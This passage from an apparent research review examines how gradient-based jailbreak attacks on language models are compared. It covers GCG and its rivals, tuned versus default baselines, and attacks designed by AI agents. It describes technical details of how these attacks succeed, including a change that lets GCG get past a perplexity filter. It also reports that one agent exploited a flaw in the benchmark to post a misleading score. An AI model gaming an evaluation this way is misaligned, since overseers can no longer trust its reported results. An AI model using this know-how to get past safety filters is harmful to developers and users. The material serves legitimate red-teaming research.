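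Comparisons that run both methods at default settings can't be trusted either, as the other rivals show. When both methods are tuned, MC-GCG's lead of 0.55 over GCG nearly disappears and AttnGCG's lead of 0.67 becomes a deficit. MAC, which smooths GCG's gradient over successive steps, leads by about half a point both before and after tuning. The default results alone don't show which leads will last, since the three leads are within 0.12 of each other.

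Most of I-GCG's remaining lead comes from Qwen-2.5-7B. With both methods tuned, I-GCG leads by 3.08 on Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.71 on Llama-3-8B and 0.28 on Gemma-7B, and is slightly behind on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Without Qwen-2.5-7B, its average lead is 0.36 at default settings and 0.18 after tuning. This lead is small compared with the noise. I-GCG has a real advantage on Qwen-2.5-7B, where it was already far ahead at default settings, but these results don't show that it is a better optimizer across models.

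### Settings that fit only one model

Picking the best of 100 trials favours settings that happened to suit the targets used in the search. I-GCG-LSGM illustrates the size of this effect on Qwen-2.5-7B:

| I-GCG-LSGM on Qwen-2.5-7B | Targets used for tuning | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Tuned settings | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Gain from tuning | 2.08 | 1.57 |

About three quarters of the gain from tuning carried over to new targets. A researcher who tuned a method on the test requests and reported its score on those same requests would also claim the other quarter. The best tuned result in the search, a loss of 1.41 for I-GCG, overstates performance in the same way, since the tuned method's loss on new targets for the same model is 2.24.

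Changing the model can do much more damage. ADC keeps several continuous versions of the suffix, improves them by gradient descent and gradually forces each one towards real tokens. On Qwen-2.5-7B, tuning lowered its loss considerably, but the same settings made it worse on all four of the other models:

| Model | ADC, default | ADC, tuned | GCG, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (used for tuning) | 8.62 | 5.24 | 5.32 |
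| Llama-2-7B | 6.63 | 10.89 | 3.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.25 | 7.02 | 3.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.57 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| Average | 4.47 | 6.03 | 3.26 |

Tuned ADC and tuned GCG do equally well on Qwen-2.5-7B. Over all five models, tuned ADC is 2.77 behind tuned GCG, although the two were level at default settings.

The likely reason is that ADC has a learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step. The best learning rate depends on the size of the gradients, which differs between models. GCG uses the gradient only to rank tokens, so multiplying every gradient by ten would leave its shortlists unchanged. Its main settings are the numbers of steps, candidates and shortlisted tokens, which probably carry over more easily between models. Panfilov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

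TAO, which scores a token swap's direction and size separately, also did worse after tuning, with an average loss of 3.46 instead of 3.26. Anyone using TAO on several models would keep the default settings and match tuned GCG, so the margin of −0.20 in the table above slightly exaggerates GCG's advantage. ADC's users would also keep its defaults, and would trail tuned GCG by 1.21 instead of 2.77. Tuning on two or three models instead of one would probably have avoided both problems, but it would have taken more computation.

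The search already took a lot of compute, with 2,500 trials in total. Running 100 trials for one method takes at least 100 attack runs, about as many as testing that method once on 100 requests. Even so, 100 trials may not find a method's best settings, especially if it has many settings to tune. The lowest loss GCG can reach with this budget may therefore be below the 3.26 it reached after tuning, and the same applies to its rivals' losses. Optuna also adjusts only the settings a method already has, so it can't add momentum to GCG's gradient or make a stuck run jump to a new starting point.

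### Attacks designed by an AI agent

*Claudini* was mainly a test of whether an AI agent could design better attack algorithms. Panfilov and colleagues gave the existing attacks and their scores to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent repeatedly proposed a new variant, wrote the code, ran it within the FLOPs budget and used the result to decide what to try next. It never had access to the final test targets.

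The best of the resulting algorithms has an average loss of 1.85, which is 1.41 below tuned GCG and 0.66 below tuned I-GCG. Tuning GCG closes a bit less than half of the gap between default GCG (4.43) and the best method in the study.

The agent's advantage came largely from combining and tuning existing methods. Its strongest algorithms for random targets combine ADC with I-GCG's change to the gradient, and most of its versions differ from an earlier one only in their settings. Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm among them. ADC was no better than GCG at default settings and much worse after tuning with Optuna, so neither score indicated that ADC would be a good starting point.

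A second agent, running the model Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination, which makes it less likely that the first agent found it by luck. The two final algorithms differ in three numerical settings and a rescaling of the loss.

The comparison with the tuned baselines favours the agent's methods in some ways. The agent ran 19 experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B, 44 on Llama-2-7B and 37 on Gemma-7B, so it worked on three of the five models used in the final test, while Optuna worked on only one. The agent's search would have exposed a method that fitted only Qwen-2.5-7B, whereas Optuna's search did not expose this problem in tuned ADC. Panfilov and colleagues also tested more than a dozen configurations on the new targets, so the lowest average among them slightly overstates the performance of whichever method achieves it.

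The agent's methods do very well on Qwen-2.5-7B, where the version with the lowest training loss has a loss of 0.26 on new targets. But on Llama-2-7B, most of them do no better than GCG at its default settings (a loss of 4.15), and tuned GCG beats them by a wide margin. This is surprising because the agent ran more experiments on Llama-2-7B than on any other model. The average over five models doesn't show that tuned GCG is still hard to beat on Llama-2-7B, the model attack papers have used most.

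Whether an agent beats a tuned baseline also depends on the agent. These are the losses on Qwen-2.5-7B, for the version that did best in training:

| Method | Training targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Agent with GPT-5.5, shortcut excluded | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| I-GCG-LSGM, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Agent with GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
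| I-GCG-LSGM, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |

The GPT-5.5 agent found a flaw in the test. Since the suffix has 15 tokens and the target has 10, a search can start from a suffix that already contains the target. A method that did this reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any other method, but it was not a better optimizer. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent not to pursue this trick and left the method out of their main comparison. Random targets prevent shortcuts based on meaning, but someone still has to check how a method gets its score.

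Panfilov and colleagues evaluated the baselines and also developed competing methods. They put more work into the baselines than most authors do. Their finding that tuned GCG is much stronger than default GCG is easier to believe because it reduces their own margin. Their margin over the tuned baselines deserves more caution, because the agent had more freedom and more models to work with.

### From loss to jailbreaks

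A lower loss on random targets doesn't correspond to a known number of additional jailbreaks. Even when one attack reaches a much lower loss than another, both can succeed on nearly every request to an easily jailbroken model, or both can fail on a model that is hard to jailbreak. Liao and Sun's failed suffixes also showed that a low average loss doesn't guarantee that the model will begin to comply. Tuning GCG removed 61% of I-GCG's margin in loss, but the share of the margin in success rate that it removes could be higher or lower.

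Panfilov and colleagues removed components from some attacks because they only make sense with harmful requests or readable text. These include feedback from a judge, pressure to write fluently, and special treatment of the answer's first token. Since these components matter for jailbreaking, Panfilov and colleagues warn that a method with a poor score here isn't necessarily a weak attack.

COLD-Attack is the clearest case. It has the worst average loss of all the methods, 17.77, but it was far ahead of GCG on Mistral-7B in the jailbreak experiments by Guo and colleagues. This was partly because it could choose among eight prompts per request, an advantage that a test of the optimizer should leave out. But papers usually compare complete attacks with GCG, including the target strings, starting suffixes and judges, and tuning GCG's four settings doesn't change any of those.

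The same applies to the attack by Jia, Pang and colleagues. They argue that GCG's simple target string limits it, and they combine several changes. *Claudini* includes only their search method, as MC-GCG. Tuning reduces MC-GCG's lead from 0.55 to 0.06, which casts doubt on the benefit of replacing several tokens per step but doesn't test the new target strings.

*TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of text optimization, is designed to study the parts that random targets exclude. It keeps MAC as the search method and adds one jailbreak-specific change at a time, such as a different loss, a handwritten starting text or a handwritten prompt template, then tests how well the resulting text works on other instructions. Such an experiment can attribute a gain to a target string or a template, whereas *Claudini* can isolate gains from the search.

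Input length could also change the ranking. The random-target task has 25 tokens, while a jailbreak prompt with a system message, a request and a full target string may have several hundred. With 250 tokens, each forward pass would use ten times as many FLOPs, and a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs would allow about 55 default GCG steps. Methods that make quick progress early would then look better than methods that need thousands of steps. The best GCG settings would probably be different too, so comparing GCG with other methods on long prompts would require tuning it on long prompts.

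The best agent-designed methods also succeeded more often than the existing attacks in tests against a safety classifier and a model hardened against prompt injection.

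## What did stronger variants of GCG show about earlier margins?

Researchers have raised GCG's reported success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from just over 50% to between 80% and 100% while keeping its basic search. The largest gains came from better starting suffixes, target strings and prompts. Better ways of choosing the next swap gained much less. Several rival attacks had claimed leads over GCG no larger than the gain from one of these changes. Beating a weak set-up of GCG by that much does not show that the rival's approach is better. The main exception is prompt with random search (PRS), a 2024 attack that kept a very large lead when other researchers reran it, though it starts with help that plain GCG does not get.

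### Better candidates and cheaper steps

GCG wastes many of its evaluations on poor candidates. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) identify three causes and change the search to address each one. The figures below come from their 2026 revision, which also covers newer models.

Their main change corrects the gradient's ranking of tokens. This ranking should be least reliable for tokens whose embedding, the vector that represents a token inside the model, lies far from that of the current token. Faster-GCG therefore adds a penalty for distance:

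$$\hat g_{t,i} = g_{t,i} + \lambda \lVert e_i - e_{x_t} \rVert$$

Here $g_{t,i}$ is the gradient for putting token $i$ at position $t$, $e_i$ and $e_{x_t}$ are the embeddings of the new and current tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. GCG ranks the most negative values highest, so the penalty moves distant tokens down the ranking. In one run with a one-token suffix, agreement between the predicted and true rankings rose from 0.044 to 0.285, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

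When drawing candidates, Faster-GCG also favours the highest-ranked tokens on a shortlist, while GCG gives every token on it an equal probability. With a shortlist of 32 tokens and the setting that Li and colleagues chose, the top token gets about 29% of the draws at its position, compared with 3% in GCG. Finally, Faster-GCG records every suffix it has tested and never tests one twice. GCG repeated an earlier suffix in about 6% of its evaluations.

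Li and colleagues compared Faster-GCG with GCG and with probe sampling, a 2024 method that uses a small draft model to estimate most of the candidates' losses. All three ran for 500 steps on Llama-2-7B with 100 JailbreakBench requests. These are the scores in per cent, with running times in brackets:

| Method | 64 candidates per step | 512 candidates per step |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58.2 (7 min) | 65.5 (49 min) |
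| Probe sampling | 49.4 (3.4 min) | 56.8 (12 min) |
| Faster-GCG | 66.0 (7 min) | 67.2 (49 min) |

The scores are averages of two judges' ratings of how harmful each response was, not the share of requests for which the jailbreak succeeded. For each request, Li and colleagues used the best result from the ten suffixes with the lowest loss.

Faster-GCG leads GCG by 7.8 points with 64 candidates but by only 1.7 with 512. The paper claims an eightfold gain in efficiency because Faster-GCG with 32,000 evaluations roughly matches GCG with 256,000. At the default budget, Faster-GCG is hardly a stronger attack on this model.

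The gain at 64 candidates also depends heavily on $\lambda$. Li and colleagues tried four values on the same 100 requests and kept $\lambda = 10$, which scored 66.0%. The others (0, 3 and 30) scored between 58.8% and 60.2%, barely above GCG. However, they then used the same $\lambda$ everywhere, and Faster-GCG scored higher than GCG on all five models with JailbreakBench and on all four they tested with AdvBench. The improvement is probably real but small, averaging 3.7 points on JailbreakBench and 5.6 on AdvBench.

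The three changes also depend on one another. Without the record of tested suffixes, Faster-GCG scored 42.2%, 16 points below GCG, probably because a search that favours the same few tokens keeps returning to the same few suffixes.

Li and colleagues gained more from two changes unrelated to the search than from their improved search. Faster-GCG++ lengthens the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens and puts it before the request. These changes raised the average over five models from 69.5% to 78.1%, and the result on Qwen3-4B from 54.2% to 77.6%. GCG could use both changes too, but Li and colleagues report no GCG run with them. The 12-point lead of Faster-GCG++ over GCG (65.8%) therefore combines a better search with settings that the baseline did not get.

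In this test, cutting the number of candidates looks like a better way to speed up GCG than probe sampling. Probe sampling with 512 candidates had a 56.8% success rate and took 12 minutes, while ordinary GCG with 64 candidates had a 58.2% success rate and took 7 minutes. Probe sampling may do better with a draft model that resembles the target more closely than GPT-2, the 2019 model that Li and colleagues used because the original method did.

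GCG reached only 2% on Llama-2-7B in JailTrickBench, apparently with 64 candidates per step. In the table, going from 64 to 512 candidates raised GCG's score by 7 points, so the batch of 64 can explain only a small part of the difference between 2% and the scores above 50% that other groups report.

GCG++ comes from *PAL*, which is mainly about attacking models through a commercial API, and it applies that attack's techniques to a model whose weights are available. Because every API query costs money, the PAL attack stops scoring a candidate once it falls behind the others in producing the target string word for word, and treats that candidate's loss as infinite. This rule eliminates suffixes that have a low total loss but fail on the first token, the pattern Liao and Sun found among their failures.

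*PAL* reports two success rates for GCG++ on Llama-2-7B, 80% in the introduction and 94% in the abstract. The introduction compares the 80% with 56% for the original GCG. That 56% matches the single-behaviour score in the 2023 paper, so the 80% and 56% may come from different experiments. Even if they don't, implementation could explain the 24-point gain, since Beyer and colleagues found that one missing space token in the target string made a 28-point difference on the same model.

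### A better starting suffix and several swaps per step

I-GCG, the attack from *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, makes three changes to GCG. (The I-GCG that Panfilov and colleagues tuned is a different method.)

- It adds a phrase to the target string in which the model describes its own answer as harmful.
- It replaces several tokens per step. After testing the single swaps, it takes the seven best and merges them one after another, so that the last merged suffix contains up to seven new tokens. It then tests the merged suffixes and keeps the one with the lowest loss.
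- It starts from a suffix that already works on an easy request, instead of 20 exclamation marks.

Jia, Pang and colleagues tested each change separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 50 AdvBench requests. They ran GCG with a 20-token suffix, 256 candidates per step and at most 1,000 steps, for a maximum of 256,000 evaluations, the same as in the default configuration. They checked responses for refusal phrases, then with GPT-3.5, then by hand.

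| Version | Success rate | Average steps | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 | 38.3 |
| New target string only | 82% | 955 | 71.6 |
| Several swaps per step only | 72% | 418 | 31.9 |
| Starting suffix only | 68% | 180 | 13.5 |
| All three (I-GCG) | 100% | 55 | 4.2 |

Each of the three changes alone raises GCG's success rate by 14 to 28 points. The new target string helps most but makes the search harder, since the runs used almost all of their 1,000 steps. The other two changes mainly save time. Without the special starting suffix, I-GCG reached 82%, the same as with the new target string alone, which suggests that the extra swaps per step add little besides speed once the target string has changed.

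I-GCG's 4.2-hour total does not include finding the starting suffix, since 50 requests at 55 steps each and 5.5 seconds per step already add up to 4.2 hours. That search could take up to 1,000 steps, or about an hour and a half. Even with that time added, I-GCG would still be more than six times as fast as GCG.

Jia and colleagues also tested GCG with different values of top-k, the setting with the least direct evidence so far. GCG's success rate was 42% with a top-k of 64, 50% with 128, 54% with 256 and 46% with 512. The default of 256 did best, but the test used 50 requests, so the best and worst values differed by only six successes. In a separate test on one request, plain GCG's loss took about 2,000 steps to level off, twice the limit in the main comparison.

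I-GCG's gains seem to depend on the model. Li and colleagues reran it on five models with 64 candidates and 500 steps, on the same requests as GCG:

| Model | GCG | I-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80.6% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.9% | 58.2% |
| Average | 65.8% | 64.8% |

I-GCG leads by 31 points on Llama-2-7B and trails on every other model. For Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues had the starting suffix that Jia and colleagues released, but they had to pick their own for the other models. I-GCG can work beyond Llama-2, since Jia and colleagues report 100% for it on Llama-3 and Gemma-1, where GCG reached 58% and 62%. But it may need a well-chosen starting suffix and target string for each model, and the step counts do not include the work of choosing them.

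### A different objective

In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Yang and colleagues who audited prompt-injection defences) keep GCG's search but change its objective. They argue that the usual target string imposes two unnecessary requirements. The model has to open with a particular sentence, although it might comply just as fully in its own words, and it has to match the end of the string exactly, so an extra blank line or a different heading style raises the loss.

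They support this by comparing losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the model answers harmless requests in its own words, its loss on the first ten tokens is between 0.04 and 0.24. GCG's loss on the target string stayed well above that range even after the suffix had started to work, so the model was complying even though the target string was still not what it would naturally have written.

Their variant adds an instruction to the prompt on how the model should begin its answer, counts only the first two tokens of the target string in the loss, and puts the optimized tokens before the request.

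The baseline in this experiment is far from default GCG. Each run optimized one universal prompt of 100 tokens for 500 steps on 20 HarmBench requests, and Yang and colleagues tested it on 200 requests. They also gave GCG a target opening that suited each model. These are the average success rates over three runs, in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Version | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
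|---|---|---|
| GCG with a suitable opening | 31.5 (27.6) | 50.8 (14.7) |
| Shorter loss only | 25.8 (19.6) | 20.7 (7.6) |
| Instruction in the prompt only | 51.0 (25.3) | 81.7 (1.2) |
| Both changes | 85.2 (0.3) | 77.8 (1.5) |

The instruction in the prompt accounts for most of the gain. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it accounts for all of it, and shortening the loss without the instruction makes the attack much worse. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct both the instruction and the shorter loss contribute, but results with the instruction alone vary so much between runs that their true average is uncertain. A related experiment on that model, which kept the instruction and computed the loss over the full target string, gave 71.8%.

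The standard deviations may matter more to readers of attack papers than the averages. A standard deviation of 27.6 over three runs means the best and worst runs were at least 48 points apart. A researcher who ran this baseline once on Llama-3-8B-Instruct could have got a success rate close to zero or above 50%, and so could have reported very different margins for the same new method. With both changes, the three runs were almost identical.

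Other attacks, including AdvPrefix, also replace the standard target string. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* drops the fixed target string and rewards responses that a judge finds harmful. The search stays much the same in all these cases, so a researcher could give GCG a better objective without changing the algorithm.

### Which earlier margins shrink

The clearest case is AutoDAN's lead over GCG on Llama-2-7B, which Liu and colleagues measured at 15 to 23 points, depending on the judge. In the test by Jia and colleagues, a starting suffix alone raised GCG by 14 points and multiple swaps by 18. AutoDAN's lead is therefore about as large as GCG's gain from starting, as AutoDAN does, with text that already works.

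JailTrickBench made GCG look even weaker. It is useful to set its Llama-2-7B results beside those of Jia and colleagues, because both groups used 50 AdvBench requests. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | JailTrickBench, GPT-4 as judge | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2 | 54 |
| PAIR | 6 | 10 |
| TAP | 12 | 4 |
| AdvPrompter | 20 | 24 (from its own paper) |
| AutoDAN | 32 | 26 |
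| AmpleGCG | 50 | 28 |

All five rivals beat GCG in JailTrickBench but lost to it in the later test. Apart from AmpleGCG's, their scores changed by at most 8 points between the tests, while GCG's changed by 52. The ranking of the attacks therefore depended almost entirely on how each group ran GCG. The claims that AmpleGCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter are stronger than GCG on this model do not hold against a better GCG run, let alone I-GCG.

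COLD-Attack's 48-point lead over GCG on Mistral-7B has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues stopped their GCG runs early and measured an attack success rate of 42%, while Jia and colleagues measured 92% for plain GCG on Mistral-7B-Instruct-0.2 after checking responses by hand. If both groups used the same version of Mistral, the early stop probably explains much of the lead.

DJA's 73-point lead over GCG is harder to judge. The changes in *Guiding not Forcing* raised GCG's universal success rate from 31.5% to 85.2% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the four models in that comparison. DJA's adaptive target strings exploit the same weakness in GCG's objective as those changes. DJA's lead over GCG with a better target string would probably be much smaller, though the two experiments differ too much to estimate its size.

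Small claimed gains over GCG are weak evidence either way. In the test by Jia and colleagues, MAC and probe sampling each scored 56% on Llama-2-7B and GCG scored 54%, a difference of one request. MAC still had a modest lead when Panfilov and colleagues gave the attacks equal budgets.

Some claims do not depend on GCG's success rate. PAIR and TAP work without access to the model's weights, and no improvement to GCG changes that. They are also faster, taking 2.3 and 2.2 hours for the 50 requests, compared with 38.3 for GCG and 4.2 for I-GCG. But speed is a weaker reason to accept a 10% success rate when I-GCG reaches 100% on the same requests in about twice the time.

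### Five attacks with one judge and one system prompt

Most of these comparisons come from researchers who were promoting their own attack. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had less reason to favor any existing attack in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They ran five existing attacks on ten models, using the same 300 HarmBench requests, judge and system prompt (a safety prompt written for Llama-2).

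GCG ran at its 2023 default settings, on one request at a time. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN followed HarmBench's implementations. BEAST, which builds its suffix one token at a time and keeps the 15 best versions at each stage, and PRS had their own settings. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | BEAST | PRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 82 |
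| Llama-2-13B | 28 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 96 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 | 5 | 15 | 14 | 94 |
| Gemma-7B | 14 | 15 | 9 | 0 | 46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 61 | 27 | 10 | 94 |
| Starling-7B | 61 | 69 | 51 | 16 | 96 |
| Vicuna-13B | 70 | 67 | 19 | 32 | 98 |
| Average | 28 | 22 | 13 | 10 | 89 |

Default GCG beats three later attacks on average and, excluding PRS, has the best score on six of the ten models. But its lead over AutoDAN depends on which models are tested. On the six Llama models, GCG averages 18% and AutoDAN less than 3%. On the other four, AutoDAN averages 53% and GCG 44%. A paper that tested only those four could honestly report that AutoDAN is the stronger attack.

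GCG also had far more computation than the attacks it beat. It could test 256,000 candidates per request, while AutoDAN could test about 6,400 (100 steps with 64 prompts each), BEAST about 9,000, and PAIR could send 60 prompts. Boreiko and colleagues recorded the FLOPs each attack used, but they let each one follow its own stopping rule instead of giving all five the same budget, so the results do not show which attack would win with equal computation.

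The absolute scores are probably somewhat low. Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 responses by hand to check the judge, a classifier from HarmBench. Its labels matched theirs 92% of the time, but it rejected 18% of the responses they counted as successful jailbreaks and accepted 4% of the others.

The shared system prompt makes the test consistent, but it may also affect the ranking. Li and colleagues used an empty system prompt for Llama models and got very different results for the same three attacks, in per cent:

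| Model | Attack | Boreiko and colleagues, safety prompt | Li and colleagues, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 36 | 58.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | PAIR | 4 | 42.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | AutoDAN | 1 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 10 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 4 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AutoDAN | 2 | 36.1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG leads PAIR by 6 points in one study and trails it by about 20 in the other. The studies also used different requests, judges and numbers of candidates, and Li and colleagues averaged graded scores, which can give credit for partly harmful answers. The system prompt still likely explains much of the difference, since Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN does poorly on Llama-2 when the system prompt is robust. GCG's lead over PAIR is therefore well supported for models with a safety prompt and doubtful for models without one.

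Boreiko and colleagues also tested the usual argument for AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, that their prompts look like ordinary text and can pass a filter that blocks gibberish. They built a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is. It estimates perplexity from counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion-token collection, and blocks any prompt with an eight-token stretch above a threshold that lets 99.9% of normal text through.

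Default GCG fell from 28% to about 1% with the filter in place, and PRS fell from 89% to 0%. The three readable attacks, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, lost at most about 6 points each. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted every attack to the filter. For GCG, the only change was to limit its shortlists to tokens that pass the filter. Adapted GCG reached 24%, ahead of AutoDAN at 19%, PAIR at 13% and BEAST at 10%, and adapted PRS reached 82%. The readable attacks therefore beat default GCG under the filter, but this one change restored GCG's lead over them.

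### What PRS adds

PRS, from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, uses a simpler search than GCG's, with no gradients. It changes some of the suffix tokens at random, keeps the change if the loss falls, and repeats. In the version that Boreiko and colleagues ran, the suffix had 25 tokens. The search ran for up to 100,000 steps and stopped early if the model gave the desired opening token a probability above 99%.

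Much of PRS's strength comes from its other components, which plain GCG lacks. It places the request and suffix inside a handwritten template designed to make the model comply, and it starts from an already optimized suffix instead of a placeholder. It can also restart the search, although Boreiko and colleagues do not list the number of restarts among their settings.

Jia and colleagues measured how much the starting suffix contributes on Llama-2-7B-Chat. PRS broke 100% of the 50 requests with its starting suffix and 50% without it, about the same as plain GCG's 54%. I-GCG fell from 100% to 82% without its own starting suffix. On this model, the starting suffix accounts for roughly all of PRS's lead over GCG.

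The template seems to matter more on weaker models. On Vicuna-13B, PRS suffixes contained the same few token pairs for nearly every request, which Boreiko and colleagues take as a sign that PRS hardly needed to search. The template and the starting suffix together were nearly enough to jailbreak the model.

The adapted version of PRS complicates this explanation. Its prepared text did not pass the perplexity filter, so Boreiko and colleagues randomly changed the failing parts until it did. PRS lost some of the advantage of its prepared text but still averaged 82%. It fell further on Llama-2-7B than on most other models, from 82% to 63%, which fits the finding that the starting suffix matters a lot there. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 97% to 96%. Either the damaged template still helped, or a long random search can make up for the loss on that model.

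Random search alone does not look stronger than a search with gradients. *PAL* includes a plain random-search attack, RAL, which reached 26% on Llama-2-7B with up to 25,000 queries. The PAL attack, which takes its gradients from a different open model, reached 48%. Without starting suffixes, the gradient-based I-GCG also did better than PRS, which uses random search, by 82% to 50%, though I-GCG had its special target string as well.

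Boreiko and colleagues' scoring also favored PRS. They judged its responses at ten points spread over each run and counted the request as broken if any of those responses succeeded. With a judge that accepts 4% of failed responses, ten independent tries would wrongly count about 34% of the requests that PRS never broke. The real inflation is probably much smaller, perhaps a few points, and could not raise an average from 28% to 89%.

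PRS probably did not win by using more computation. On the first 50 HarmBench requests with Llama-2-7B, it used a median of $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. A full default GCG run on a 200-token prompt would use roughly $7 \times 10^{17}$, about 20 times as much. These figures leave out the work of writing the template and finding the starting suffix, as Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that such prepared material loses its value once developers train their models to resist it.

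PRS's lead over default GCG is therefore solid evidence that PRS is the stronger complete attack, which matters for judging a model's safety. On Llama-3.1-8B, a developer who tested only default GCG would have seen a 10% success rate, while PRS reached 97%. But this lead doesn't show that random search is better than GCG's search. Testing that would require giving GCG the same template, starting suffix and restarts. The closest existing comparison is on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where GCG with a starting suffix and a better target string matched PRS at 100%.

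## When is the default configuration a fair baseline?

Researchers have good reasons to use GCG's default configuration, and it is a fair baseline for the narrow claim that a new attack beats the version of GCG readers already know. It is a weak baseline for the claim that the new attack searches better, because tuning might have given GCG the same gain.

### The case for the defaults

Using the same GCG settings across papers makes their results easier to compare. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a framework for testing attacks against defences, notes that jailbreak studies already differ in what the attacker knows, how many queries they allow and how they select the results they report. If every group also tuned GCG in its own way, the baseline would vary too. With fixed settings, a reader who finds a 56% success rate for GCG in one paper and 20% in another can at least rule out tuning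 as the cause.

The defaults also come from the people who invented the attack, which protects the baseline from poor choices by a competing researcher. *Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models* (2024) used the original papers' batch sizes and step counts to make sure that the older attacks performed well. A researcher who picks new settings for GCG may pick poor ones, even unintentionally, and still describe the result as a tuned baseline.

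Tuning also has no clear stopping point, because the best settings depend on the model. To break defended versions of one instruction-tuned Llama model, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* used GCG with 100 suffix tokens and 500 steps. A defended Llama-2-Chat needed 200 tokens and about 1,500 steps. Settings can overfit to the requests used to choose them. In the settings search by Panfilov and colleagues, the loss on the tuning targets kept falling after the loss on other targets had stopped improving. Tuning GCG on the test requests would therefore inflate its score.

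Tuning GCG also takes more compute than most groups would use on somebody else's method. One default run takes 256,000 candidate evaluations. Trying three values for each of the four settings gives 81 configurations, and testing each on 50 requests takes 4,050 runs. If the average run is as large as a default one, that is about a billion evaluations, or 8,100 to 16,200 processor hours at the speed *PAL* reports.

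I find the argument about overfitting the most convincing of these, but it is a reason to tune on separate requests rather than to skip tuning. The default is not a fixed reference in practice, which weakens the argument for using it as one. Papers that cite the 2023 attack run it with anything from 12,800 to 256,000 evaluations per request.

### The case against

Researchers nearly always develop a new attack by trying variants and keeping what works, often on the benchmark they later report. Each variant is a tuning trial. GCG at default settings gets no such trials, so the new attack's margin over it reflects tuning effort as well as merit.

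Comparing the best of many variants of a new attack with a single run of GCG can show a gain even when the new attack is no better. Suppose that both attacks break any request with a probability of 50%, and that the researchers try 20 equally good variants of the new attack on the same 100 requests and report the best. Each variant's score has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, while a single GCG run will score about 50%. The paper would then report a 9-point gain. Real requests differ in difficulty, which makes scores less variable and the effect smaller. But real variants also differ in quality, so choosing among them produces genuine gains that an untuned GCG baseline doesn't get.

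Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise researchers who propose an attack either to compare it with baselines tuned by an AI agent or to apply the same tuning to their own method. They evidently want the baseline tuned in both cases, since they add that comparisons with untuned defaults "risk overstating the novelty of the contribution". The second option is best read as allowing a new method the same tuning if it can't beat the tuned baseline without it. Read on its own, that option would also allow a tuned new attack to be compared with default GCG, the comparison that favored I-GCG most in their data.

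They do not offer the option of leaving both methods untuned. That would be better than tuning only one, but their own results show its weakness, since some methods that beat GCG at default settings lost their lead once both had been tuned. An untuned comparison is also hard to arrange, because the inventors of a new method usually choose its published default settings after seeing results.

Tuning can take fewer runs than the full 81-configuration grid because an automated search does not have to try every combination. A search with 100 trials on five development requests takes 500 runs, an eighth of the grid and as many as testing five attacks on 100 requests. The agents that Panfilov and colleagues used to design attacks ran on five A100 processors each, with subscriptions priced at $20 to $200. A group that can afford to develop a new attack can afford these resources.

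However, the result also depends on who or what does the tuning. When the researchers gave an agent running GPT-5.5 only GCG to start from, it mostly adjusted GCG's settings and made little progress, reaching a loss of 6.03 on its training targets. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 2.12 from the same start, partly because it found a faster GCG variant online. Two papers that both report tuning the baseline may therefore have improved it by very different amounts.

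### Giving every method the same number of iterations

Researchers often try to make comparisons fair by giving every attack the same number of steps, but a step is a different thing in each attack. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of many jailbreak methods, notes that GCG counts rounds of optimization while TAP, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts, counts all queries to the target. It calls a direct comparison of the two unfair. For attacks that use a helper model, it counts each rewrite of the prompt as one step. It gives GCG and COLD-Attack 500 of their own steps, on the grounds that their performance and efficiency are then comparable to those of the other methods. This is risky in a ranking, because a baseline's budget should not depend on how well the baseline performs.

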